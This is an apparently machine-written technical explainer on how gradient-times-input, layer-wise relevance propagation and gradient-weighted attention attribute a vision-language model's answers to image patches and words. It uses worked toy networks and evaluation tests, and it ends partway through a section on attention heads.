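# Gradient-times-input, layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient-weighted attention: when they agree, when they differ, and which one tracks the evidence a vision-language model uses

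## What do the three methods measure, and how can one tell which is right?

An attribution method scores how much each part of an input contributed to one output of a neural network. A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and replies in text, so the parts are image patches and words. People usually view the patch scores as a heat map over the image. *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026) uses the example question "Is there a tennis racket?" Suppose the model answers "Yes" and we explain that answer with each of the three methods. Gradient-times-input highlights specks scattered over the whole image, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) highlights the racket and part of the player's arm, and gradient-weighted attention highlights a blurry region of the court. These maps are invented, but the methods can disagree in this way about the same model's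 answer to the same question about the same image.

### From image patches to an answer token

A network called the vision encoder first cuts the image into small squares, or patches, and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). A further layer converts these vectors into visual tokens, which are in the language model's format and each stand for one patch or several merged patches. The visual tokens sit in the same sequence as the question's tokens, which are words and pieces of words. According to *Through the LENS* (2026), LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, takes in visual features only at the input, while Qwen3-VL also injects features from several levels of its encoder into several early layers of the language model.

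The language model is a decoder, a stack of transformer layers that generates one token at a time. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Each block adds its output to the token's existing vector, and this addition is called the residual connection.

An attention block contains several heads working side by side. Within a head, every token has three vectors computed from its current state: a query, a key and a value. The head takes the dot product of the receiving token's query with the key of each token it can see, and a function called softmax turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The head then sends the receiving token a mixture of the values in those proportions. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) writes the block's whole update to token $j$ as a sum over heads $h$ and source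 tokens $i$:

$$\Delta_j = \sum_h \sum_i \alpha_{ji}^{(h)} f_i^{(h)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the attention weight and $f$ is the vector that the head carries over from token $i$. A visual token can have a large weight and still contribute almost nothing to "Yes" if its vector has no bearing on the answer, so attention weights alone explain the answer poorly. Both $\alpha$ and $f$ also depend on the input, which will cause considerable problems for gradient-times-input.

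After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. An attribution method explains a single number, called the target score. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), for instance, uses the logit of the predicted next token. The answer token is the generated token that carries the answer. Ky and colleagues first find this token ("Yes", "No" or an option letter) in the model's reply and then explain it.

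The derivative of the target score with respect to a number inside the network is the rate at which the score would change if that number changed very slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradient, which consists of these derivatives for all the input values and attention weights.

### Three kinds of score

Gradient-times-input multiplies each input value by its derivative and sums over the channels of a token, that is, over the entries of its vector. With $z$ for the target score and $x_{ic}$ for channel $c$ of token $i$, the attribution is

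$$R_i = \sum_c x_{ic}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_{ic}}$$

In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021) say that explanations of this general kind should give a feature a large score only if it is present in the input and the output is sensitive to it. The racket could fill half the frame and still score near zero if small changes to its patches don't affect the model's output for "Yes". The method therefore measures sensitivity to small changes, scaled by the input, which need not match the effect of removing a whole patch.

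LRP splits the target score among the neurons of the last layer, then splits each neuron's share, called its relevance, among the neurons in the layer below, and repeats this until it reaches the patches and words. One of several explicit rules sets the shares at each layer. Samek and colleagues compare the procedure to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, because each neuron passes all the relevance it receives from above to the layer below.

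Gradient-weighted attention works on the attention weights instead of the input values. It multiplies each weight by the derivative of the target score with respect to that weight, usually removes the negative results, averages over heads and combines the layers. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) describes the aim as keeping attention links that are both used and useful for the current prediction. An older method, attention rollout, multiplies the raw attention matrices across layers without using a gradient, so at a given position it produces the same map for "Yes" as for "No". *GLIMPSE* (2025) takes the gradient from one token's logit, which makes the map specific to that token. If an umbrella in the player's hand lowered the logit of "Yes", a signed method could show the umbrella as counter-evidence, but a method that keeps only positive values could not.

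The three methods measure different quantities, so nobody should expect their maps to agree in general. Some disagreements may involve no error, because a patch can have a small share of the score and a high local sensitivity. Problems arise when someone reads all three maps as showing which parts of the picture the model relied on.

### Conservation

Attributions satisfy conservation when they add up to the target score:

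$$\sum_i R_i = z$$

Suppose a toy model computes $z = 2x_1 - x_2$, with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, so the score is 5. Gradient-times-input gives 6 to the first input and −1 to the second, which add up to the score. This property is called conservation, and it makes the size of each attribution meaningful as well as its rank. For example, a patch with 2 points out of a logit of 5 accounts for two fifths of it. Without conservation, the order of the patches may still be informative, but the individual numbers are hard to interpret.

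LRP is designed to conserve relevance. Samek and colleagues show that relevance carries over in full from one layer to the next when the layers have no bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds whatever its input. A bias can absorb some of the relevance, which then never reaches a patch or a word. Integrated gradients has a similar property, called completeness. This method averages the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the real input. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* states that the method's attributions sum to the target score at the real input minus the target score at the baseline.

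Conservation is not enough to show that a method is right. A method that gave every patch and every word an equal share of the logit would satisfy conservation, but it would be useless for identifying which of them the model relied on.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Most people who see the three maps of the tennis photograph will prefer the one that highlights the racket. They are judging plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing this from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning behind the prediction. They describe a hypothetical judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation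 may be the worst outcome.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement, because anyone who could tell by looking whether a map was faithful would already understand the model and not need the map. They also object to human-provided labels, because these carry expectations about what the model should do, and an explanation has to work for wrong answers too. They doubt that any method will ever be strictly faithful, since an explanation is an approximation and loses information, and they would rather measure degrees of faithfulness on particular models, tasks and inputs.

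Researchers also have no correct map to compare these maps against. As Samek and colleagues point out, making one would require an expert who knows how the network decides, so researchers have to test maps indirectly.

### Perturbation tests

A perturbation test removes or restores parts of the input in the order that an attribution ranks them, and tracks the model's confidence in its answer. If the model relied on the top-ranked patches, its confidence should fall quickly as they are removed. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) defined the two common versions in *RISE*. Deletion starts from the full image and removes the highest-ranked pixels first. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first. The score for each is the area under the curve of confidence against the fraction of the image changed.

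Write $f$ for the model's probability of giving the answer, $T$ for the question, $I$ for the image, $I_k$ for the top-ranked fraction $k$ of its patches and $I_\emptyset$ for the blank or blurred image. In the notation of Ky and colleagues, the two areas are

$$\text{deletion} = \int_0^1 f(I \setminus I_k,\, T)\,dk \qquad \text{insertion} = \int_0^1 f(I_\emptyset \cup I_k,\, T)\,dk$$

A good map has a small deletion area and a large insertion area, so many papers report insertion minus deletion, where higher is better. As an invented example, suppose a model starts with 0.9 confidence in "Yes" and the patches are removed in five equal steps. If confidence goes 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, the deletion area is 0.20. If restoring the patches in the same order gives 0.1, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, the insertion area is 0.76 and the difference is 0.56. If a random ordering instead gives 0.9,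 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 during deletion and the same values in reverse during insertion, both areas are 0.50 and the difference is zero.

Deletion tends to reward sharp maps, whereas insertion tends to reward more spread-out ones. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) observes that deletion starts near the real image and insertion starts far from it, at an artificial baseline. The results also depend heavily on what replaces the removed regions. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas for a balloon, so they use a blurred canvas for insertion and a constant colour for deletion. Ky and colleagues blur the removed patches in both cases, because a blacked-out patch can be so unlike the training data that the model behaves erratically.

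In the tennis racket example, Ky and colleagues use a box that a human drew around the racket as a stand-in for a perfect attribution map. On such examples, the deletion curve stays nearly flat. They attribute this to a flaw in the test: the text can carry enough information to sustain the answer, so the test penalizes a correct map. They may be right, but the curve would also be flat if the model had never used the racket's pixels, in which case the human box would be plausible but unfaithful. Deleting image patches alone cannot distinguish these two cases. Deleting the words as well, both separately and together with the patches, can help.

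### Localization tests

A localization test checks whether the highest attributions fall inside a region that people marked as relevant. The simplest is the pointing game of Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. Find the single highest point on the map. If it lies on the marked object, count a hit, and otherwise a miss. Accuracy is

$$\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

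which Zhang and colleagues compute for each object category and then average, with a tolerance of 15 pixels around each object. The map does not have to cover the full extent of the object.

Intersection-over-union takes extent into account. The researcher first converts the map into a region, commonly by keeping everything above a threshold and drawing the tightest box around it. The score is the area this region shares with the human box, divided by the total area the two cover together, so a perfect match scores 1. Precision (the fraction of the predicted region that lies inside the human box) and recall (the fraction of the human box that the prediction covers) help explain the score. If the racket's box takes up 5% of the photograph, a map that highlights everything has a recall of 100%, but its precision and intersection-over-union are only 5%. A badly chosen threshold can give a reasonable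 map a low score.

Neither score can measure faithfulness unless we know that the model used the marked region. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that recognizes cows by the grass around them. A faithful map of that network would highlight the grass and should fail any test based on boxes around cows. Similarly, a vision-language model might answer "Yes" about the tennis racket because of the court and net in the image. A map highlighting the court would then be right, but it would miss in the pointing game and get a poor overlap score, while a map highlighting the racket would pass both tests and misrepresent the model. Zhang and colleagues show a real classifier whose map for "sink" highlights the faucet, since the two often appear together. They list this as a failure, but the map may well correctly show what the classifier had learned.

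One remedy is to check the region before using it. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) use only questions that the model answers correctly. They keep an example only if the answer flips when they edit the X-ray to remove the finding from the experts' box, and stays the same when they edit the area outside the box. This makes the box far better evidence of what the model relied on, but the model may need only part of it, and the procedure excludes every question the model answers incorrectly.

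Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026), in *GridVQA-X*, control the model instead. They generate grids of coloured shapes with questions such as "Is there any red circle to the left of a blue pentagon?", and train the same architecture on two versions of the data. In one version, red circles appear only in positions that satisfy the question, so a model can ignore the pentagon and just look for red circles. In the other, red circles also appear in positions that don't satisfy it, so the model has to work out the spatial relation. A faithful method must explain the two models differently, even when both answer "Yes" to the same grid.

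## When is LRP exactly the same as gradient-times-input?

LRP and gradient-times-input give identical scores in a network of ReLU units when LRP uses its basic rule, the epsilon-rule. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes a positive input on unchanged. Two groups proved this equivalence in 2016, but people have since overstated it by claiming that LRP is just gradient-times-input. The short proof shows which features of a network or a rule make the two methods differ.

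### The epsilon-rule

A neuron $j$ multiplies the activation $a_i$ of each neuron below it by a weight $w_{ij}$, sums the products and adds a bias $b_j$. The result is its pre-activation:

$$z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j$$

Neuron $j$ then applies an activation function $f$, such as ReLU, to get its activation $a_j = f(z_j)$. The product $a_i w_{ij}$ is neuron $i$'s contribution to neuron $j$, which can be negative.

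Suppose neuron $j$ has received relevance $R_j$ from above. The epsilon-rule splits it among the neurons below in proportion to their contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

The sum runs over all the neurons that $i$ feeds into, since $i$ collects a share of relevance from each. If two inputs contribute 6 and −2, the pre-activation is 4, and a relevance of 4 splits into 6 and −2, so one input gets more than the whole amount and the other gets a negative share. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero when positive and negative contributions almost cancel. With $\epsilon$ at zero, the rule is also called LRP-0 or the z-rule.

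LRP starts by giving the answer's logit a relevance equal to its value and every other output a relevance of zero. At an activation function, it passes the output's relevance to the input unchanged.

### Why the scores coincide in a ReLU network

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, proved the equivalence by cancelling denominators. Set $\epsilon$ to zero and follow the relevance that neuron $i$ receives from neuron $k$, two layers up, through neuron $j$ in between:

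$$\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\cdot\frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\,R_k$$

If $j$ is an active ReLU unit, then $a_j = z_j$ and the two cancel, as they do at every hidden layer. The only denominator left is the target score at the top, which cancels against the starting relevance because they are equal. This leaves $a_i$ times the product of the weights along the path, and summing over all paths gives the activation times the gradient. If $j$ is inactive, then $a_j = 0$, so the path carries no relevance, and the derivative along it is also zero.

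Max pooling, which older image networks use to shrink their feature maps, outputs the largest of several values. LRP sends all the relevance to that value. The derivative is 1 for that value and 0 for the others, so the two methods still agree.

The last cancellation requires the starting relevance to equal the top neuron's pre-activation. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is 0, so Shrikumar and colleagues start from the linear value before the final sigmoid or softmax. So for an answer token, the equivalence holds for the logit but not for the probability.

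In *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) gave a separate proof for networks with ReLU and max pooling. They treated each bias as an extra input neuron whose activation is always 1.

### LRP as a modified gradient

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) extended the result to other activation functions in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. A gradient is a sum over all the paths from an input to the target score. Each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes $f'(z)$ of the activation functions along it. Their Proposition 1 states that epsilon-rule LRP is the input times the same sum, with every slope $f'(z)$ replaced by the ratio $f(z)/z$.

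The proof is by induction. Write $G_j$ for this modified gradient of the target score with respect to $a_j$, and assume that $R_j = a_j G_j$ in some layer. This holds at the top, where the relevance is the score and the derivative of the score with respect to itself is 1. One layer down, the epsilon-rule gives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,a_j G_j = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{f(z_j)}{z_j}\,G_j = a_i G_i$$

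The last step is the usual chain rule with the ratio in place of the slope. So if the formula holds in one layer, it also holds in the layer below, and so on down to the input.

The two methods agree whenever $f(z)/z = f'(z)$. For ReLU, both sides are 1 above zero and 0 below it, which gives the first part of Proposition 3, that epsilon-rule LRP equals gradient-times-input when ReLU is the only nonlinearity. Solving the equation shows that $f$ must be a straight line through the origin on each side of zero. Leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope below zero, also meets this condition. Shrikumar and colleagues state their result for all piecewise linear activations, which is slightly too broad. A ReLU capped at 6 is piecewise linear, but at $z = 8$ its slope is 0 and $f(z)/z$ is 0.75.

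Three further conditions apply:

- $\epsilon$ must be small enough to ignore.
- The denominator must include the bias.
- The network must have no multiplicative units, meaning that it never multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Attention and normalization layers in a transformer do exactly this.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Take two inputs, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, and three hidden units:

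$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 3$$
$$h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) = 0$$
$$h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 0.5x_2) = 1$$

The output weights are 2, 3 and 1, so the target score is $S = 2h_1 + 3h_2 + h_3 = 7$.

The second unit is inactive, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 2 = 4$, and with respect to $x_2$ it is $2 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 0.5 = 1.5$. Multiplying by the inputs gives gradient-times-input scores of 4 and 3.

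LRP starts with a relevance of 7 and splits it into 6 for $h_1$, 0 for $h_2$ and 1 for $h_3$. The inputs contribute 1 and 2 to the first unit, so its relevance of 6 splits into 2 and 4. The inputs contribute 2 and −1 to the third unit, so its relevance of 1 splits into 2 and −1. The totals for the two inputs are again 4 and 3, which add up to the score.

Even where the two methods agree, their attributions can differ from the effect of removing an input. Setting $x_2$ to zero makes the hidden units 1, 1 and 2, so the score stays at 7 even though $x_2$ has an attribution of 3. The score doesn't fall because removing $x_2$ also switches on the second unit, which $x_2$ had been holding at zero. Setting $x_1$ to zero instead lowers the score by 3, although its attribution is 4. Shrikumar and colleagues point out more generally that an inactive ReLU unit has a gradient of zero, but the fact that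 it is inactive can still carry information. LRP has the same weakness where it equals gradient-times-input.

### What biases and a larger epsilon change

Adding a bias of 1 to the first hidden unit raises its activation to 4 and the score to 9. The derivatives are unchanged, so gradient-times-input still gives (4, 3). In LRP, the first unit now has a relevance of 8, and its denominator is $1 + 2 + 1 = 4$. The inputs receive 2 and 4 from it as before, and the bias takes the remaining 2. Both methods therefore assign 7 of the 9 points to the inputs. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, suggest checking software by setting all biases to zero, in which case the relevances should add up to the logit exactly.

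Some implementations may leave the bias out of the denominator so that no relevance is lost. The first unit's relevance of 8 then splits into 2.67 and 5.33, and the totals are about (4.67, 4.33). These add up to 9, but they no longer equal gradient-times-input. The ranking can also change. With a bias of 2, the score is 11 and this version gives (5.33, 5.67), which ranks $x_2$ first, while gradient-times-input still gives (4, 3).

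The stabilizer usually matters less. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses $\epsilon = 0.001$, which would change the scores in the original network without biases from (4, 3) to (3.997, 2.999). *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses 0.1 in every layer and describes this as relatively large. In the same network, that value would give (3.70, 2.92), and the total score would fall by 0.38. Units with small pre-activations, such as the third one, lose the largest share of their relevance. Because $x_1$ ranks first due to that unit, a large enough $\epsilon$ changes the order. The inputs tie at $\epsilon = 1$, and $x_2$ leads at larger values.

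A larger $\epsilon$ can reduce noise. When contributions of 10 and −9 nearly cancel, the basic rule turns one unit of relevance into 10 and −9, and a larger denominator shrinks both. Arras and colleagues see $\epsilon$ as a drawback because its value is somewhat arbitrary. Computing the same scores through gradients involves no division, so it needs no stabilizing constant.

### Smooth activation functions

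Many language models use smooth activation functions such as SiLU and GELU in place of ReLU. SiLU is

$$f(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

At $z = 1$ its slope is 0.93 and its ratio $f(z)/z$ is 0.73, so gradient-times-input gives more weight to a path through this unit than LRP does. At $z = -2$ the slope is −0.09 and the ratio is +0.12, so the two methods give the path opposite signs.

Replacing ReLU with SiLU in the original network lowers the score to 5.64, partly because the second unit now outputs −0.27 instead of zero. The two methods give:

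| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum | Target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 4.25 | 2.99 | 7.24 | 5.64 |
| LRP, epsilon-rule | 4.17 | 1.47 | 5.64 | 5.64 |

The score for $x_2$ differs by a factor of two, and gradient-times-input no longer satisfies conservation, even though the network has no attention layers.

Ancona and colleagues interpret the ratio $f(z)/z$ as the average slope of the activation function between 0 and $z$, provided $f(0) = 0$, whereas $f'(z)$ is the slope at $z$ alone. Gradient-times-input therefore describes how each unit responds to a tiny change in its current input, while LRP describes its average response as the input goes from zero to its current value. LRP seems the better choice for explaining a whole score.

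This interpretation fails when $f(0)$ is not zero. A sigmoid at $z = 0.01$ has a slope of 0.25 but a ratio of about 50, so a single unit near zero can dominate the map. Ancona and colleagues trained image classifiers with four activation functions on MNIST handwritten digits. Epsilon-rule LRP failed to produce meaningful maps for sigmoid and for softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that is also above zero at the origin. SiLU and GELU avoid this problem because they are zero at the origin.

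### Rules that favour positive contributions

The epsilon-rule is only one of LRP's rules. The z-plus rule ignores negative contributions and divides the relevance among the positive ones:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'} (a_{i'} w_{i'j})^+}\,R_j$$

Here $(\cdot)^+$ keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. In the original ReLU network, the first hidden unit has only positive contributions and still passes 2 to $x_1$ and 4 to $x_2$. The third unit passes all its relevance, 1, to $x_1$. The totals are (3, 4), which also add up to 7 but reverse the ranking of the inputs.

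The z-plus rule and the basic rule compare the input with different reference points. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, derive the z-plus rule from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its slope around a reference point. They find this point by lowering only the positively contributing inputs until the neuron's relevance is almost zero. For the third unit, $x_1$ drops from 1 to 0.5 and $x_2$ stays the same, so $x_1$ gets all the relevance. Kindermans and colleagues show that the basic rule uses a reference point where every input is zero. Setting $x_2$ to zero raises the unit's pre-activation, so $x_2$ gets a negative share.

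Samek and colleagues also give the alpha-beta rule, which handles positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha\,\frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'} (a_{i'} w_{i'j})^+} - \beta\,\frac{(a_i w_{ij})^-}{\sum_{i'} (a_{i'} w_{i'j})^-} \right) R_j$$

Choosing $\alpha - \beta = 1$ conserves relevance if the neuron has contributions of both signs. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the z-plus rule. They recommend $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ partly because the maps look good and sharp, which is a judgement of plausibility.

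The gamma-rule gives positive weights extra influence without discarding the negative ones. In the form that *NoiseGrad* (2021) uses, it is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} (w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\,R_j$$

At $\gamma = 0$, the $\gamma$ rule is the same as the basic rule. As $\gamma$ grows, negative contributions matter less, and the rule approaches the z-plus rule if activations are non-negative.

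The next table shows how each rule splits one point of relevance at a neuron with contributions of 10 and −9, and what that rule gives for the original ReLU network.

| Rule | Split for contributions 10 and −9 | Scores for $(x_1, x_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-rule, $\epsilon \to 0$ | 10, −9 | (4, 3) |
| Gamma-rule, $\gamma = 0.25$ | 3.57, −2.57 | (3.67, 3.33) |
| Gamma-rule, $\gamma = 1$ | 1.82, −0.82 | (3.33, 3.67) |
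| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 2, −1 | does not conserve: two neurons have no negative contributions |
| Z-plus | 1, 0 | (3, 4) |

Every row except the first differs from gradient-times-input, even though the network has only ReLU units. The order of the two inputs flips at $\gamma = 0.5$, so which one looks more important depends on the choice of $\gamma$.

Removing the inputs one at a time favours the epsilon-rule here, because only removing $x_1$ lowers the score. The same test favours the z-plus rule in other networks, such as one with hidden units $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(2.5x_2 - 2x_1)$, where both inputs and both output weights equal 1. The epsilon-rule gives (1, 2.5) and the z-plus rule gives (3, 0.5). Removing $x_1$ lowers the score by 1, and removing $x_2$ lowers it by only 0.5. We can't determine from arithmetic alone which rule is more faithful for a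 real model.

### What purely positive rules lose

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) make the strongest criticism of these rules in *When Explanations Lie*. They argue that when a rule has no negative shares, the explanation gradually stops depending on which output is being explained.

In a toy network with two neurons per layer, the first neuron in each layer passes 60% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 40% to the second, and the second neuron passes on 30% and 70%. Explaining answer A starts with all the relevance on the first neuron, and explaining answer B starts with all of it on the second. After one layer the two explanations are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7), which differ by 0.3 in each entry. Each further layer multiplies the difference by 0.3 again, so after five layers it is about 0.002, and both explanations are near (0.43, 0.57).

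Sixt and colleagues prove a general version. Passing relevance down one layer multiplies it by a matrix, which has no negative entries under the z-plus rule. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The upper layers can then change the scale of the map but not its pattern.

They tested this on 200 images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two convolutional image classifiers. They first compared the maps for the correct class and a random class using SSIM, a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images. SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that should converge in theory, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. They also replaced the relevance in an upper layer with random vectors and passed these down. Under almost every modified rule, the results pointed in nearly the same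 direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ converged too, despite its negative shares.

The basic LRP rule did not converge because, according to Sixt and colleagues, it is equivalent to gradient-times-input. They class it as a gradient method for the same reason. Its negative shares keep the explanations distinct. Suppose the neurons in the two-neuron network pass on shares of (2, −1) and (−1, 2) instead. Each layer then triples the difference between the two explanations. It also triples any small error, which helps explain why these maps look noisy. Sixt and colleagues found the same trade-off in the alpha-beta rule, which stopped converging when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were large enough but then gave rather noisy maps.

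A loss of class sensitivity would be a serious problem when explaining a vision-language model. If the maps for "Yes" and "No" to the tennis racket question were nearly the same, neither could show why the model preferred one answer. Sixt and colleagues did not test transformers, so the size of the effect in them is unknown.

### Mixing rules by layer

Defenders of LRP reply that different layers can use different rules. A common approach applies the basic rule near the output, where it preserves the difference between answers, and a rule that favors positive contributions nearer the input, where noise is worse. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) reports that researchers usually combine rules to get the best results, and that the gamma- and epsilon-rules remove some of the noise.

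A theoretical reason for this recipe is that the basic rule implicitly assumes noise-free data, as Kindermans and colleagues show. In their small experiment on handwritten digits, the rule's maps were crisp on clean images and got worse as they added noise. They cite earlier evidence that noise decreases towards the upper layers, so they consider the rule reliable there and advise caution in the lower layers.

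Sixt and colleagues examined one such mixture, with the basic rule in the final dense layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, randomizing the network's weights changed the maps, but mostly by brightening or dimming parts of the same fine pattern. On ResNet-50, the mixture did not solve the problem. Mixing thus seems to restore some sensitivity to where the evidence is, but little to which details within a region matter. A map with one score per patch mainly needs to show where the evidence is, so the reply may be stronger for vision-language models than it was for pixel maps. Researchers often use the gamma-rule in the vision encoders of these models.

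*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) instead argues that maps from modified rules represent the input information that the network uses in its decision and are not scores of the inputs. The maps may still be valid as pictures under this interpretation, but each patch's score can no longer be read as a share of the logit.

Mixing also requires someone to choose the constants and the mixture for each dataset, as *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* points out. Without a correct map to tune against, it's tempting to choose the settings whose maps look best.

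### Is LRP "just gradient-times-input"?

Koenen and Wright (2023) state in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* that LRP's simple rule is equivalent to gradient-times-input if the network includes only ReLU activations. LRP and gradient-times-input are not equivalent in general, and Koenen and Wright add that not all variants of LRP count as gradient-based.

The claim does contain some truth, because software can compute many LRP rules by multiplying an input by a gradient. The gradient just has to come from an altered network. Arras and colleagues rewrite an activation function as

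$$\hat f(z) = z \cdot \left[\frac{f(z)}{z}\right]_{\text{constant}}$$

and treat the bracket as a constant in the backward pass, a step known as detaching. The output is the same as before, but the derivative is now $f(z)/z$ instead of $f'(z)$, which is the replacement in Ancona and colleagues' Proposition 1. A similar trick reproduces the z-plus rule. In the third hidden unit of the worked network, the positive contributions sum to 2 and the unit's value is 1, so the software multiplies the positive part by a constant of 0.5. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ becomes $2 \cdot 0.5 = 1$, and $x_1$ receives 1, as it should. Sharing this code with gradient-times-input doesn't make the scores the same.

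The difference is large in practice. Arras and colleagues had language models choose between a singular and a plural verb, then checked whether the verb's subject was among the two words or word pieces with the highest scores. On Llama-3.2-1B, a text-only transformer, it was in 37% of cases with plain gradient-times-input, 69% with LRP and 24% with random scores. This is a localization test, so it can't establish which method is more faithful.

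The opposite mistake is to treat any result in which LRP beats "gradients" as evidence against the equivalence. Samek and colleagues (2016) reported that LRP beat sensitivity analysis in a perturbation test on photographs. Sensitivity analysis uses the size of the gradient without multiplying it by the input, so the result doesn't show whether LRP would have beaten gradient-times-input. If a paper says only "LRP", readers can't tell whether its maps are equivalent to gradient-times-input. They also need to know the rule, its constants and how it treats biases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists modified backpropagation rules among the hidden choices that can make an attribution method fail.

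## Why does gradient-times-input stop adding up in a transformer?

LRP and gradient-times-input are equivalent only if the network never multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Transformers multiply such quantities in every layer, so the gradient-times-input scores no longer add up to the target score. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) traced the failure to attention heads and LayerNorm, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size. They also found that two small code changes repair it.

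### Gradient-times-input as a propagation rule

Ali and colleagues start by rewriting gradient-times-input as if it were a form of LRP. Take any component of the network with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_j$. The gradient-times-input score of $y_j$ is $R(y_j) = y_j\,\partial z/\partial y_j$, where $z$ is the target score, and the chain rule gives the scores one step further down:

$$R(x_i) = x_i \sum_j \frac{R(y_j)}{y_j}\cdot\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

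In a linear layer, the derivative is the weight $w_{ij}$, so gradient-times-input is the same as the epsilon-rule with $\epsilon = 0$. In any other component, it also divides relevance among the inputs, although nobody designed it to. To find where conservation fails, Ali and colleagues check whether the relevance going into each component equals the relevance coming out.

Each input's share of an output $y_j$ is its score, $x_i\,\partial y_j/\partial x_i$, divided by $y_j$, so the shares add up to $\frac{1}{y_j}\sum_i x_i\,\partial y_j/\partial x_i$. By Euler's homogeneous function theorem, this sum is $n$ if multiplying all the inputs by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^n$. A linear layer without biases has $n = 1$ and conserves relevance. A product of two inputs has $n = 2$, so it doubles the relevance. With inputs 2 and 3, the product is 6, but each input scores 6, for a total of 12. A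 quotient has $n = 0$, so its scores cancel. With inputs 6 and 3, the quotient is 2 and the scores are 2 and −2. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2025) proves the product and quotient results for parts of a neural network, counting the biases as extra inputs.

### Attention heads

An attention head gives receiving token $j$ the output

$$y_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ji}\,x_i$$

where $\alpha_{ji}$ is the attention weight on token $i$. (The matrix that produces the value vectors is an ordinary linear layer, so Ali and colleagues treat it separately.) The input enters this formula twice, because the weights also depend on the tokens. A small change to token $i$ changes what the head carries over from it, and it also changes how much the head attends to it. Gradient-times-input counts both effects.

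Proposition 3.1 of Ali and colleagues gives the size of the excess. Write $s_{ji}$ for the attention score before the softmax, and $x'_j$ for the token that supplies the query. Then

$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(s_j, x)^\top \frac{\partial z}{\partial y_j}$$

The covariance runs over the tokens that the head attends to, weighted by their attention weights. It is zero only if the scores are unrelated to the tokens' contents, which is unlikely, since the head computes the scores from the same tokens. The factor of 2 appears because the covariance is counted once for the tokens supplying the keys and once for the token supplying the query. Ali and colleagues assume that the scores and the token vectors average to zero, but the equation holds without that assumption because both extra terms in their general derivation are already covariances.

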